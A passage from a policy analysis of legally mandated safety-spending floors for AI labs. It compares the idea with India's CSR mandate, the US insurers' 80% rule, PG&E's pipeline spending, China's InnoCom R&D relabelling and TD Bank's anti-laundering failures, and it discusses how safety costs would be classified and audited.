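Ten companies over one year is thin evidence, and there was no control group because the rule covered every large company. Unusually generous spenders might have moved back towards the average without the rule. Dharmapala and Khanna checked for this. If spending was returning to the average of about 1%, companies that began between 1% and 2% should have cut theirs, but they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. This doesn't rule out a return towards the average among the ten highest spenders, but that alone wouldn't have produced a spike at 2%.

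The 2% floor may have become a ceiling simply because it was the number everyone had in mind. Dharmapala and Khanna also suggest an explanation based on reputation. Suppose that before the law, good companies spent 4% and the rest spent nothing, so customers could identify the good companies by their spending. Once the rest have to spend 2%, a good company might need to spend 8% to stand out as much as before. If that isn't worth the money, it may as well spend 2% like everyone else.

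Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that companies that had spent voluntarily before the mandate also cut their social spending. These companies advertised more afterwards, probably to recover some of the lost goodwill, and their share prices and operating performance fell. In an earlier version of the research, their social spending dropped by 67%, according to Columbia Business School. The ten large companies cut theirs by less than a fifth as a share of profit, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is very uncertain.

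Dharmapala and Khanna, however, found that companies under the rule became less likely to advertise at all. Both results could be right, because companies new to social spending may have used it in place of advertising, while those that had long relied on it for their reputation may have had to find another way to maintain that reputation.

The mandate may also have changed what directors talk about. A senior executive quoted by Columbia Business School said that boards now ask "does it count as CSR and does it meet the legal requirements" instead of discussing what their companies do. A lab's safety committee could end up with the same agenda.

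Of 53 large companies with usable reports, about a third spent 2% or more in the first year, and nearly all the others used the law's option to explain why they hadn't. They wrote that the rule was new, or that they hadn't had time to find good causes. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of the 100 largest companies were still below 2%, according to Columbia Business School.

India's parliament later removed most of that freedom. Since January 2021, a company has had to transfer any money it fails to spend to a fund on an official list, or to a separate account if the money belongs to a continuing project. A company that doesn't make the transfer faces a penalty of twice the amount or 10 million rupees, whichever is less. That penalty is trivial for a big company, but the duty to transfer matters more, because a company that complies gains nothing by underspending. The AI Futures Project's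 plan lets labs donate compute to outside safety groups, and a law could require such a donation to cover any shortfall.

### Insurers and the 80% rule

Since 2011, American health insurers have faced a spending minimum with a stronger sanction. To make insurance cheaper, the Affordable Care Act requires them to spend a set share of their premiums on medical claims and certain efforts to improve the quality of care. The minimum is 80% in the markets for individuals and small employers, and 85% in the market for large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference, so one that collects $100 in premiums from individuals and spends $79 of it on claims and quality owes those customers $1.

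Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018) argue in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* that requiring insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on claims weakens their incentive to control costs. An insurer pays staff to query bills and bargain with hospitals. If they hold claims below $80 on a $100 policy, the saving goes to customers and the insurer gets no return on what it paid the staff. The rule also lets an insurer keep more when claims are higher. On $80 of claims it can keep $20 for administration and profit, and on $88 it can keep $22, provided customers will pay $110 for the policy.

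To test this, Cicala and colleagues used insurers' accounts for each state from 2005 to 2013. They averaged the share of premiums each insurer had spent on claims over the five years before the rule, then compared insurers below the threshold with those already above it. In the individual market, the low spenders had averaged 71%. Once the rule began, their share rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the others, most of the way to the threshold. Their claims costs per customer rose by about 7% on average over the three years, and by 11% in the third. Premiums showed no lasting change, though they dipped in the first year in one version of the analysis. For employers' policies, claims rose by about 2%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

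Cicala and colleagues think it unlikely that sicker customers explain the extra claims. Other parts of the Act, including a right for people under 26 to stay on their parents' insurance, started at about the same time and could have left the low spenders with sicker customers. But even if enrolment had grown by 20%, near the top of what the data allow, the newcomers would have had to be 42% sicker than existing customers to account for the extra claims. Relabelling was also too small to explain them.

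The extra spending was therefore real, but nobody knows exactly what it paid for. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of it had probably lowered patients' out-of-pocket costs. Some may also have gone to hospitals and doctors because insurers bargained less hard. That would mostly benefit doctors rather than patients, so it is unclear whether the rule did good overall.

The agency that runs the rule cites refunds and higher ratios as evidence of success, and the rule did well by that standard. The share of people with individual policies whose insurers spent less than 80% on claims fell from 52% in 2010 to 30% in 2013. But the rule was meant to lower premiums, and they stayed roughly the same, making it an unusually well-documented case of means-ends decoupling.

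Unlike the Indian companies, insurers above the threshold did not drop to it, and the distribution of ratios above 80% hardly changed. This is likely because no insurer had been paying claims to look good. An insurer with a ratio of 87% probably had it because of competition, its customers' health or its nonprofit status, and the rule changed none of those.

Some of a lab's safety spending, such as security and misuse monitoring, protects its product, and most of that would probably continue under a low legal minimum. Long-term research that a company funds partly for its reputation is more like corporate philanthropy in India, and a lab already spending more than the minimum would be more likely to cut that research.

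A spending floor could also weaken a lab's incentive to save money, though less than it weakened the insurers'. Suppose the example lab spends exactly the required $2.5 billion, and its engineers find a way to do $400 million of monitoring for $200 million. The lab must still spend the other $200 million on safety. If the head of safety controls the budget, that money pays for more research, so the team has a reason to look for further savings. If the finance department controls the budget, nobody there gains from cheaper monitoring, and the engineers may never get time to build it.

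### Approved money at Pacific Gas and Electric

California's utilities commission sets the prices Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) can charge, based largely on the company's forecast costs, including the cost of maintaining and replacing pipes. Approving those costs doesn't set a minimum spend, and if PG&E spends less than forecast, it can keep the difference as profit, at least until the next price review. The case is still useful because people later tried to establish whether money meant for safety was spent on it.

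On 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The commission's safety staff had Overland Consulting audit the company's spending. *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (Harpster, 2012) gives the audit's revised totals for the gas transmission and storage business. From 1997 to 2010, PG&E spent $39.9 million (about 4%) less than the approved amount on operations and maintenance, and $116.7 million (about 7%) less on capital projects. Between 1999 and 2010, the business took in $435 million more than it needed to earn its authorised return.

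PG&E's expert reviewed the same period and concluded that the company had overspent by $19 million on operations and maintenance and by $262 million on capital projects. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* likewise found that spending had equalled or exceeded the approved amounts. One dispute was over $22 million that PG&E had spent responding to the explosion, which its expert counted as an ordinary operating cost.

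On capital projects the two sides were $379 million apart, mainly because for nearly every year there was no approved figure to compare with. The commission had accepted settlements on PG&E's rates without ruling on each cost, so the experts had to guess what the settlements had allowed for pipes. Wetzell (2014), the judge who heard the case, found in *Presiding Officer's Decision* that neither side's method could show whether PG&E had spent too much or too little. The company's accounts also didn't separate safety costs from other costs.

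The exception was 2004, when the commission had ruled on the costs itself. Both sides had an explicit number to compare spending against, so they had much less to argue about. They largely agreed that PG&E spent about $70 million less than approved that year, which was nearly a third of the total by Harpster's figures.

Wetzell thought it mattered more whether PG&E had spent less than safe pipes required, regardless of the approved amount. The evidence on this was mostly physical, and the company hadn't rebutted it. PG&E had committed to replacing 15 miles of transmission pipe a year, but it dropped that programme in 2000 and replaced 25 miles over the following decade instead of 165. It also cut the number of unionised maintenance workers on the system from 302 to 220 between 1998 and 2010.

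The company also switched to cheaper ways of inspecting pipes. Devices that travel inside the pipe covered 54% of the miles it assessed between 2005 and 2008, but only 13% in 2009 and 2010. Its engineers strongly preferred these devices, but an internal review called them "not financially viable at current funding rates". A yearly total of miles inspected would not have shown the change.

A second Overland audit covered the smaller pipes that carry gas to streets and homes. It found that PG&E had collected $50 million from customers for that network between 1999 and 2010 but had not spent it there (Claims Journal, 2013). The auditors couldn't say exactly where the money had gone, and blamed ineffective management. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said that in recent years it had spent more on improvements than it received.

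In 2015, the commission ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay $1.6 billion, including $850 million for pipeline safety work, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*. That is about ten times the shortfall Overland had alleged for the transmission business, though the penalty was for running the system unsafely, not for underspending.

A lab could end up in the same argument after an accident, with experts on each side reconstructing what its safety budget must have been. To avoid that, the rule would have to state the required amount in advance, and the lab would have to record safety spending separately as it happened. The PG&E case also shows that a required amount isn't enough by itself, because a company can meet it by paying for the wrong kind of inspection.

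### When the base triples every year

The spending increases in India and among the insurers were mostly genuine, but they are weaker evidence about labs than they look, because the money went to outsiders who could complain if it never arrived. Indian companies must spend their 2% outside their ordinary business, and insurers pay claims to hospitals and doctors. Most of a lab's safety spending goes on its own staff using its own chips, so nobody outside would notice if it stopped.

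Growth is the other big difference. India averages three years of profit, which evens out good and bad years. But suppose the example lab's R&D budget has tripled every year to reach $10 billion. Its budgets in the three previous years were about $3.3 billion, $1.1 billion and $0.4 billion, which average $1.6 billion. A 25% floor on that average requires about $400 million, which is only 4% of the current budget and less than the lab already spends on safety. If the budget had doubled each year instead, the floor would be about 7% of the current budget.

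The floor has to be a percentage of the current year's budget, and growth then makes a high floor easier to accept. If R&D triples to $30 billion next year, a 25% floor requires $7.5 billion for safety. The rest of the research budget can still grow from $9.4 billion to $22.5 billion, so no team's budget has to be cut. Managers usually find it much easier to give a team a smaller increase than to cut its budget.

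Finding enough good researchers would be harder still, because safety spending would have to rise more than twelvefold in a year, and each extra dollar would probably achieve less. Indian companies said they hadn't had time to find good uses for 2% of their profit, and a lab in this position could say the same far more credibly.

Growth can also make a low floor bind without anyone cutting safety spending. A 5% floor would require no extra spending from the example lab today. But if R&D triples while safety spending only doubles, to $1.2 billion, the safety share falls from 6% to 4% and the lab has to find another $300 million. In a company that grows slowly, a low floor does little except give the more generous spenders an excuse to cut back. In one that grows this fast, it could stop safety spending from falling steadily behind R&D, so the case for starting at 5% is stronger than the Indian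 figures alone suggest.

The example lab might still let its share slip from 6% to 5%, which would mean $100 million less for safety at today's budget and $300 million less at next year's. Raising the floor over time should help, but it matters how the regulator decides when to raise it. If the regulator waits to see what labs can manage, a lab that spends 10% under a 5% floor shows that its competitors could do the same, and that it could probably be made to spend more itself. A cautious finance director would therefore keep the figure close to 5%. Fixing the timetable in advance would remove that reason for holding back.

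## What counts as safety spending, and how costs are relabelled

The example lab's 6% depends on what its accountants count as safety spending. Suppose the $600 million consists of $200 million for filters that block dangerous requests, $150 million for security, $100 million for tests of dangerous abilities, $50 million for interpretability (research into what goes on inside a model) and $100 million for other safety research. The lab also spends $1 billion on training its models with human feedback, which it books as ordinary development. A regulator who counted that training as safety work would put the lab at 16%. A stricter regulator might exclude the training, and also the filters and security because any software company needs them, which would put the lab at 2.5%. To meet a 25% floor, the lab would have to find another $900 million under the first regulator and $2.25 billion under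 the second.

Researchers who study the labs from outside have the same difficulty. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, sorted papers on generative AI from five large AI companies and six American universities. They classed 383 of the companies' 2,157 papers, about 18%, as safety and reliability research. Their definition covers everything from training methods to policy research on products already in use, and they count training from human feedback as alignment work. An earlier study they cite included only technical research done before a model's release. Neither definition is wrong, but a lab that could choose between them would prefer the broader one, because it counts more of the lab's work as safety.

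### Five kinds of work with mixed purposes

Training from human feedback is the hardest of the lab's five main items to classify. People compare pairs of answers, the company trains a second model to predict which answers they prefer, and it then trains the main model to produce answers the second model scores highly. Companies use this both to teach models to refuse help with crimes and to turn a program that merely continues a text into an assistant people will pay for. A single training run may teach a model to withhold instructions for a nerve agent, lay out a spreadsheet properly and apologise less. The training can even do some harm. Strauss and colleagues mention sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a side effect that alignment researchers have overlooked.

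An accountant could split the cost of a training run in proportion to its examples. If 8% of them concern dangerous requests, the lab could charge 8% of the cost to safety. This method is crude, since a few examples may have most of the effect on the model, but someone else can check the count.

Jailbreak filters are easier to classify. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, and the filters are usually smaller models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They add almost nothing to the main model's abilities, but they do overlap with product quality, because the same filter can also stop a bank's chatbot from swearing at customers. Their cost also rises with traffic. If the example lab's customers sent twice as many requests, its filter bill might go from $200 million to $400 million, and its safety spending would rise from 6%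 to 8% of R&D without any new safety effort. Dean and Larsen avoid this by putting such filters in a separate category outside R&D.

Security spending is hard to classify because a lab would buy some security anyway. Thieves who copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove its safeguards. They also get a trade secret worth billions, so a lab has good commercial reasons to keep them out. Even so, the AI Futures Project judges that American labs are still far from secure against a hostile state's hackers. A rule could credit only the measures aimed at such hackers, if the drafter could list them.

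Tests of dangerous capabilities check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or hack into a power company. Their purpose is mostly safety, but testers have to get the best performance they can out of a model to know how dangerous it is, and product teams can use the same techniques. A graded set of hacking tasks would also make good training material for a coding model. The tests therefore clearly count as safety spending only as long as the lab keeps the tasks out of training.

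Interpretability researchers study what a model's internal calculations represent, partly in the hope of noticing when it conceals something. Engineers can also use the results to find faults in a product, and understanding today's models better might suggest how to build stronger ones. An auditor can easily confirm that a project was about interpretability, but nobody can know in the year the money is spent whether the work will later speed up capability research.

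The two kinds of overlap call for different responses. Ordinary security and politeness filters do little to speed up AI development, and the objection to counting them toward the floor is that the lab would have bought them anyway. Capability spillover can come even from spending the lab would not otherwise have done, and it may increase the danger the floor was supposed to reduce. In modelling its plan, the AI Futures Project assumed that devoting 25% of compute to safety would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% directly to capability research. The plan leaves only 5% for capability research, so the spillover would double the effective compute for it. A better estimate of the spillover would be worth funding.

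### When a better model looks like a safer one

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how much safety benchmarks overlap with tests of general ability. They combined each language model's scores on standard ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmark results followed that score across many models. Many of the safety benchmarks followed it closely, so a company could report progress on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. The paper's title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains in this way.

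That is a useful check on claimed results but a poor rule for classifying spending. A test can be worthwhile even if its scores correlate strongly with general ability, since a model that gives fewer false answers is more useful and, in some uses, safer. If the correlation is weak, the test measures something other than general ability, which could be trivial. Benchmark scores also don't show what a particular project cost or whether it caused the improvement.

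Later proposals handle this problem differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites the study as a reason to require developers to justify in writing any activity they claim only reduces risk. Dean and Larsen count anything with a capability benefit as capability work, and the AI Futures Project would prefer that regulators not draw the line between safety and capability work at all. None of the three proposals has yet been applied to companies that must meet a numerical target, a situation Chinese tax officials have some experience with.

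### What Chinese companies did at the threshold

China's InnoCom programme lets certified high-tech companies pay 15% tax on their profits instead of the usual 25%. From 2008, a company had to report R&D spending of at least 6% of sales if it was small, 4% if it was medium-sized and 3% if its sales exceeded 200 million yuan, or about $30 million. It also had to meet conditions on its staff and products and pass a special audit. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines the tax records of around 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

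A suspicious number of companies reported R&D at or just above their threshold. Small companies clustered at 6%, medium ones at 4% and large ones at 3%, and no group clustered at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned companies showed no clustering before 2008, when they had other tax breaks, but clustered at 3% once they lost them. Chen and colleagues used companies well away from each threshold to estimate how reported R&D would have been distributed without the tax cut. In 2011, average reported R&D across the affected range was higher than that estimate by about 25% among large companies, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

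A quirk of Chinese accounting made the relabelling detectable. Companies there report R&D as one part of administrative expenses, alongside managers' salaries, business travel and office equipment. If an accountant moves a manager's salary into R&D, R&D rises and other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. When these other expenses were plotted against the R&D share, they dropped abruptly at each threshold. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. The drop didn't appear at the thresholds for companies of other sizes.

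Chen and colleagues also looked for other tricks, but found no sign that companies understated their sales to raise the percentage or relabelled costs from outside the administrative account. Inventing expenses would have been difficult because the tax office keeps records of companies' invoices with their business partners.

The drop doesn't prove misreporting. Some companies may really have cut administration to pay for research, or taken more care to record research they had previously missed. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, their other main estimates hardly changed.

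To estimate the relabelling, they built a model in which each company chooses how much research to do, how much to relabel and whether to seek the tax cut. They fitted it to the large companies, which do more than 80% of the R&D. On average, relabelled costs made up 24.2% of the R&D that participating companies reported. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth, and companies with few good research opportunities relabelled the most. Real R&D also rose, by about 16% at the median company, and the same company often both did more research and relabelled other costs.

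### The same shares at the example lab

The 24.2% is a share of all the R&D the companies reported, including research they would have done anyway. A better match for the lab's extra $1.9 billion is the 30% of the increase in reported R&D that Chen, Liu and colleagues attributed to relabelling in an earlier version of the study (2018, revised 2019). At that rate, the lab would relabel $570 million and add $1.33 billion of real safety spending, so its true share would be 19.3%, not 25%. Applying the final version's 24.2% to the whole $2.5 billion would give $605 million of relabelled spending and a true share of about 19%.

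A lab like the tenth-percentile company would relabel about $108 million. A lab like the ninetieth-percentile company would relabel about $1.06 billion, leaving its true safety share at 14.4%, still more than twice what it spent before. Relabelling on the Chinese scale would therefore make the floor much weaker than it looked, but not ceremonial.

There are reasons to expect more relabelling from a lab than from the Chinese companies. Their programme was voluntary, and at least half of the large companies that might have joined didn't, but a lab couldn't opt out of a legal minimum. The lab would also have to quadruple its safety share, while the Chinese companies that came furthest roughly tripled their R&D share. And most of the lab's other $9.4 billion of R&D is technical work on the same models, which is easier to pass off as safety than office furniture is to pass off as research.

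A heavier fine for missing the spending floor might not help. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a bigger tax cut led companies to do more real research but also raised the share of spending they relabelled. A heavier fine would probably have the same mixed effect, because it would give labs more reason to reach the floor by any means. The law would need a separate penalty for misclassifying costs.

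The regulator would have a large advantage because there are only a few frontier labs. Chen and colleagues argue that relabelling becomes riskier for companies when officials can concentrate their checks on a small group. But half a dozen labs provide too little data for a statistician to find a sudden drop at a threshold. A fall in one lab's product research spending wouldn't prove relabelling either, since a lab that honestly moved $1.9 billion from product research to safety would show the same fall.

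A simpler safeguard would make the lab restate the previous year's accounts under the new definition. If it started counting its $1 billion of human feedback training as safety, the restated figure would rise from 6% to 16%, and readers could see how much of the rise to 25% came from new spending.

### Publishing what the floor pays for

The AI Futures Project's plan would avoid many of these arguments by making labs publish the work they do with the required compute. A lab that used that compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would do better to run that research on its remaining compute and keep the results private. Auditors would mostly have to check that the work was published, which takes far less judgement than deciding what it was for.

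A lab that has to publish everything in an experiment will be reluctant to use its newest code and algorithms, so researchers may study systems that differ from the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests a compromise in which labs would, by default, publish all results and all code apart from agreed exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases, and the auditors would make sure that any capability progress was still published. The auditors would therefore still have to judge capability effects, but only for part of the work.

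Requiring publication also does little to stop labs from counting product-quality work as safety spending. A filter tuned to one lab's model and customers is still worth most to that lab after its competitors have read about it. Some safety work shouldn't be published, such as a lab's security arrangements or the details of a test in which a model gave useful advice on making a pathogen. The rule suits interpretability and general alignment research much better than the rest of the list.

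As an alternative, the AI Futures Project would have auditors confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the lab would gain by putting any capability insights into its main models. The regulator would then adjust the floor for that gain. Research on the newest systems could stay confidential, but the auditors would have to value unpublished results, which few people outside the labs can do.

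### Sorting the work job by job

Dean and Larsen would keep the distinction between safety and capability work and require companies to apply it to every computing job. The log for an R&D job would link to any further jobs and AI agents it started. These links matter because a small job with an innocent description could start a large one.

Under their definition, a job that advances capabilities at all is capability work, even if it also improves safety. They admit they can't define the category precisely, and they don't think they need to as long as nobody can advance capabilities much through work classified outside it. This standard suits the cap they want on capability research.

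Under the same definition, training that made a model both more honest and more useful would not count toward a spending floor, while a project that could never improve any model would count in full. Labs would then have a reason to prefer projects that can't improve their models, though some of the best safety work probably also makes models more useful.

The random sample of about 30 project descriptions in each disclosure would catch a fair amount of misclassification. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capability category belonged elsewhere, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. It would be harder to estimate how much was misclassified. At the Chinese rate of 24%, the sample would include about seven misclassified projects on average, but could easily include three or eleven by chance. Reports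 every two weeks would provide about 780 descriptions a year and a much better estimate, although long projects would keep reappearing. All this assumes that a reader can recognise a misclassified project from a description the company wrote.

Dean and Larsen estimate an error of about 6%, assuming extra measures against cheating. If they mean six percentage points of total compute, a reported 25% could be anything from 19% to 31%. If they mean 6% of the reported figure, the range is 23.5% to 26.5%, which a regulator could accept. They say in the blog edition that they aren't very confident in any given detail of the scheme, so it would be unwise to base a penalty on the narrower range.

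Dean and Larsen worry about executives who lie, staff who hide things from executives, and classifications that drift in the company's favour without anyone meaning to deceive. Drift seems the most likely of the three, because a researcher who has to label an ambiguous job, and knows the company is short of its target, doesn't need to be told to call it safety work. They expect the disclosure itself to give some protection, because a chief executive and board who had to stand behind the numbers would probably start checking them.

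### Borrowing from the rules on training costs

Casper and colleagues' seven accounting principles cover how to count training cost and compute for laws that apply only to models above a certain threshold of either. A developer trying to stay under such a threshold wants the total to look small and the exempt safety work to look large. A lab trying to meet a percentage floor for safety spending would have similar incentives.

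Casper and colleagues' main principle is to count everything a developer spends on making a model, including failed experiments and the training of any other model it learned from. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That sum left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek had used to train V3. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended leaving out discarded branches and repeated computations, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. The loophole would be big under a spending floor, because if the example lab could limit its base to $2.4 billion of final training runs, its existing $600 million of safety spending would already be 25% of that base.

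The proposal would exempt work only if the developer does it purely to reduce risks to society and it doesn't make the model more capable. Its examples are removing child abuse images from training data, training models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. The developer would have to list each exemption in an itemised report and give a reason an auditor could examine. Lawyers could soon turn those reasons into standard paragraphs, but an itemised claim would still give an auditor something specific to dispute, unlike a single percentage.

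Two of the other principles would carry over well to a safety floor. Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for money and compute because a developer can swap one for the other, for instance by replacing human-written data with machine-generated data. A floor in both units would make that substitution less useful. Their definition of development leaves out human labour, so a payroll floor would need its own rules. They also suggest revising the standards every three or six months. Revising a safety floor that often would help its definition keep up with research, but would make percentages hard to compare from year to year unless labs restated the old figures.

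### Which items an auditor could check

| Item | What an auditor could check | What would remain arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Which model the lab tested, and whether it kept the tasks out of training | How much of the effort to improve the model's test performance counts |
| Interpretability | The subject of each project, and whether the lab published it | Whether the findings will help to build stronger models |
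| Jailbreak filters | Which topics each filter covers, and how much traffic it reads | How to divide a filter that also protects customers' reputations |
| Security | Invoices and staff time for measures on a fixed list | What the lab would have bought without the rule |
| Training from human feedback | The share of examples that concern dangerous requests | Whether that share reflects the cost or the benefit |

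Dangerous-capability tests and interpretability are the best candidates for a spending floor that auditors could enforce soon. The costs of filters and security are easy enough to measure, but legislators would do better to require the protection itself, because there is no reason to make a lab spend more if it can stop thieves cheaply. Human feedback training should be left out of the floor, or counted only where it concerns dangerous requests, because the example lab spends more on it than on everything else on the list combined.

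A narrow list has drawbacks too. Labs would fund tests and interpretability whether or not those were the most useful things to do, and would get no credit for training methods that made models more trustworthy. A given percentage would also be harder to meet. On the narrow list, the example lab has $150 million of spending that clearly counts and another $100 million it would have to justify project by project, so it starts at between 1.5% and 2.5%. A 5% floor, which the lab already met when it was reporting 6%, would then force it to at least double its qualifying spending. Legislators would therefore need to settle the definition before debating the percentage.

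## Compliance departments in banks: money, rank and authority

Once the law has settled what counts as safety, a lab still has to give the money to somebody, and much depends on what that person is allowed to do with it. Banks have long faced this problem with their compliance staff, who make sure the bank follows its own rules and the law, and their risk staff, who estimate what the bank could lose and try to limit it. Like a lab's safety team, both cost money immediately and hinder sales, and there is little to see when they do their job well.

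### How a bank looks for laundered money

Money laundering means moving criminal money until it looks lawful. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, an American bank must have written controls against laundering, a named officer in charge of them, trained staff, independent testing and checks on customers. It must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, but criminals avoid this by making smaller deposits. In 1996 the government therefore added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when it judges activity to be suspicious.

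In a large bank, software first checks transactions against rules called scenarios. One scenario might flag several cash deposits just under $10,000 in the same week. A match produces an alert, which an analyst either closes or passes on for investigation. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank generally has 30 days to report it to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which forwards reports to investigators. The bank may also close the account.

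The scenarios largely determine how many analysts the bank needs. A manager can reduce alerts and payroll by raising a threshold from $5,000 to $9,000, without anyone having to decide to let a criminal through.

### TD Bank's flat budget

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States and part of a Canadian group, became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. For most of the previous decade, the group had expected every department, including anti-money-laundering, to keep its budget flat while revenue grew, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". According to the criminal charge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (2024), spending on the American anti-money-laundering programme was lower in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, although the bank's profits had risen by about 26%.

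Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's software monitored only about 8% of the bank's transactions. It left out most cheques and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and household bills. The unmonitored transactions totalled $18.3 trillion, 74% of the value of all transactions. Some of them carried little risk, but the bank never systematically reviewed the decision to leave them out.

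The controls TD did have could be close to useless. In 2020 the bank extended two existing monitoring scenarios to Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. The scenarios flagged deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days, but TD capped a customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in thirty days, so they could catch almost nothing. Executives then told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, that the bank had scenarios monitoring Zelle, which was true only in a literal sense.

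The OCC had also told TD in 2015 to watch high-risk customers more closely. The bank began a project to do this, but managers halted it in 2016 for lack of resources. They revived it, then halted it again in 2017, partly because of its cost. The bank never finished the project, though its compliance executives told examiners three years in a row that it was in development.

Staff also fell behind. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018. Until about the summer of 2019, one person reviewed every request to close a retail account. Between 2018 and 2021, accounts awaiting closure received more than $5 billion.

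Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest network, sometimes deposited over $1 million of cash in a day into accounts in other people's names. He gave the staff who served him more than $57,000 in gift cards. He told investigators that he had tried many banks and that TD's rules were by far the loosest.

TD agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four authorities, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). The law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for every day that a bank lacks a working compliance programme. Monaco said in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea* that the Justice Department had never before sought that maximum. Over almost ten years, the maximum fine came to about $1.8 billion, which the department reduced by 20% for partial cooperation and repairs. TD Bank Group told investors that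 its American banks also may not grow beyond $434 billion in assets and must give priority to funding and staffing the repairs.

The facts are unusually solid for a corporate scandal, because TD accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's account as true in the *TD Bank N.A. plea agreement* (2024). FinCEN's order makes further claims that TD neither admits nor denies, including the most striking one about money, that the bank knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers".

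This case supports a spending floor. Staff proposed specific controls, and managers postponed or dropped many because they cost too much. A vaguer duty had already failed. When TD paid $37.5 million in 2013 over an earlier fraud, FinCEN's director said that poorly resourced and poorly trained staff were unacceptable, but the bank went on to hold its budget flat for years. A regulator relying on the EU code's "appropriate" resources could easily have the same problem with an AI lab. If TD did spend about a tenth of what its peers spent, a floor at half the peer average would have required it to spend five times as much.

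The floor would have to be a share of something that grows, because a fixed sum would soon have become another flat budget.

It is harder to say how much good the extra money would have done at TD, because the officer in charge of the American programme had little control over it. The officer needed a superior's approval for the yearly budget and every hire. The staff who ran the monitoring software reported to the same superior, and the officer considered problems with the software somebody else's job.

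The officer did not push very hard either. In their yearly self-assessments, both the officer and the superior listed keeping costs flat as an accomplishment. When staff drafted a briefing that proposed searching further for suspects and reconsidering the bank's rules on cash deposits, the officer told them to remove those suggestions. FinCEN blames the monitoring failures on severe underinvestment and a piecemeal approach to fixing them. A spending floor would have dealt with the underinvestment but left the same officer and superior in place with the same incentives.

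### How more reports can carry less information

A bank can also spend a good deal on compliance without helping anyone. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how this could happen with suspicious activity reports. A bank handles one transaction, which is either laundering or legitimate. It can pay to examine the transaction and receive a signal that is usually right. It then decides whether to report the transaction. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and chooses how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transaction the bank didn't report, but does not fine it for reporting an innocent customer.

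Suppose, for illustration, that 10 transactions in every 1,000 are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Then 9 of the 10 laundering transactions look suspicious, and so do 99 of the 990 legitimate ones. If the bank reports only what looks suspicious, it files 108 reports, of which one in twelve is laundering, and it misses one laundering transaction among the 892 it doesn't report.

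In the model, the government investigates a transaction harder the more likely it is to be laundering. If the costs are such that the government uncovers the truth about 1% of unreported transactions, it uncovers the truth about 74% of reported ones and prosecutes between six and seven of the ten cases of laundering.

Reporting a transaction that looks innocent costs the bank *c*. Not reporting it costs, on average, *q* × *I* × *F*, where *q* is the chance that it is laundering, *I* is the chance that the government finds out, and *F* is the fine. If *q* is 1 in 892, *I* is 1% and a report costs $100, the bank should report the transaction once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million. The same reasoning applies to every other innocent-looking transaction, so the bank reports all 1,000.

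The government then learns nothing from a report, because every transaction has one. It can only investigate all transactions equally, and in this example it uncovers the truth in 9% of them.

| What the bank does | Reports | Share that is laundering | Launderings prosecuted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't examine transactions | 0 | none filed | 0.9 |
| Reports only what looks suspicious | 108 | 8.3% | 6.7 |
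| Reports everything | 1,000 | 1% | 0.9 |

Reporting everything produces no more prosecutions than reporting nothing, and it costs more. But a fine can also be too low. If examining a transaction costs the bank $20, the fine must be at least about $340,000 to make examining worthwhile. Useful fines lie between that figure and the one at which the bank starts reporting everything.

Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would investigate serious crimes harder anyway, and a bank would already be more likely to be fined for anything it missed. Most legislators would find lower fines hard to explain after a terrorist attack.

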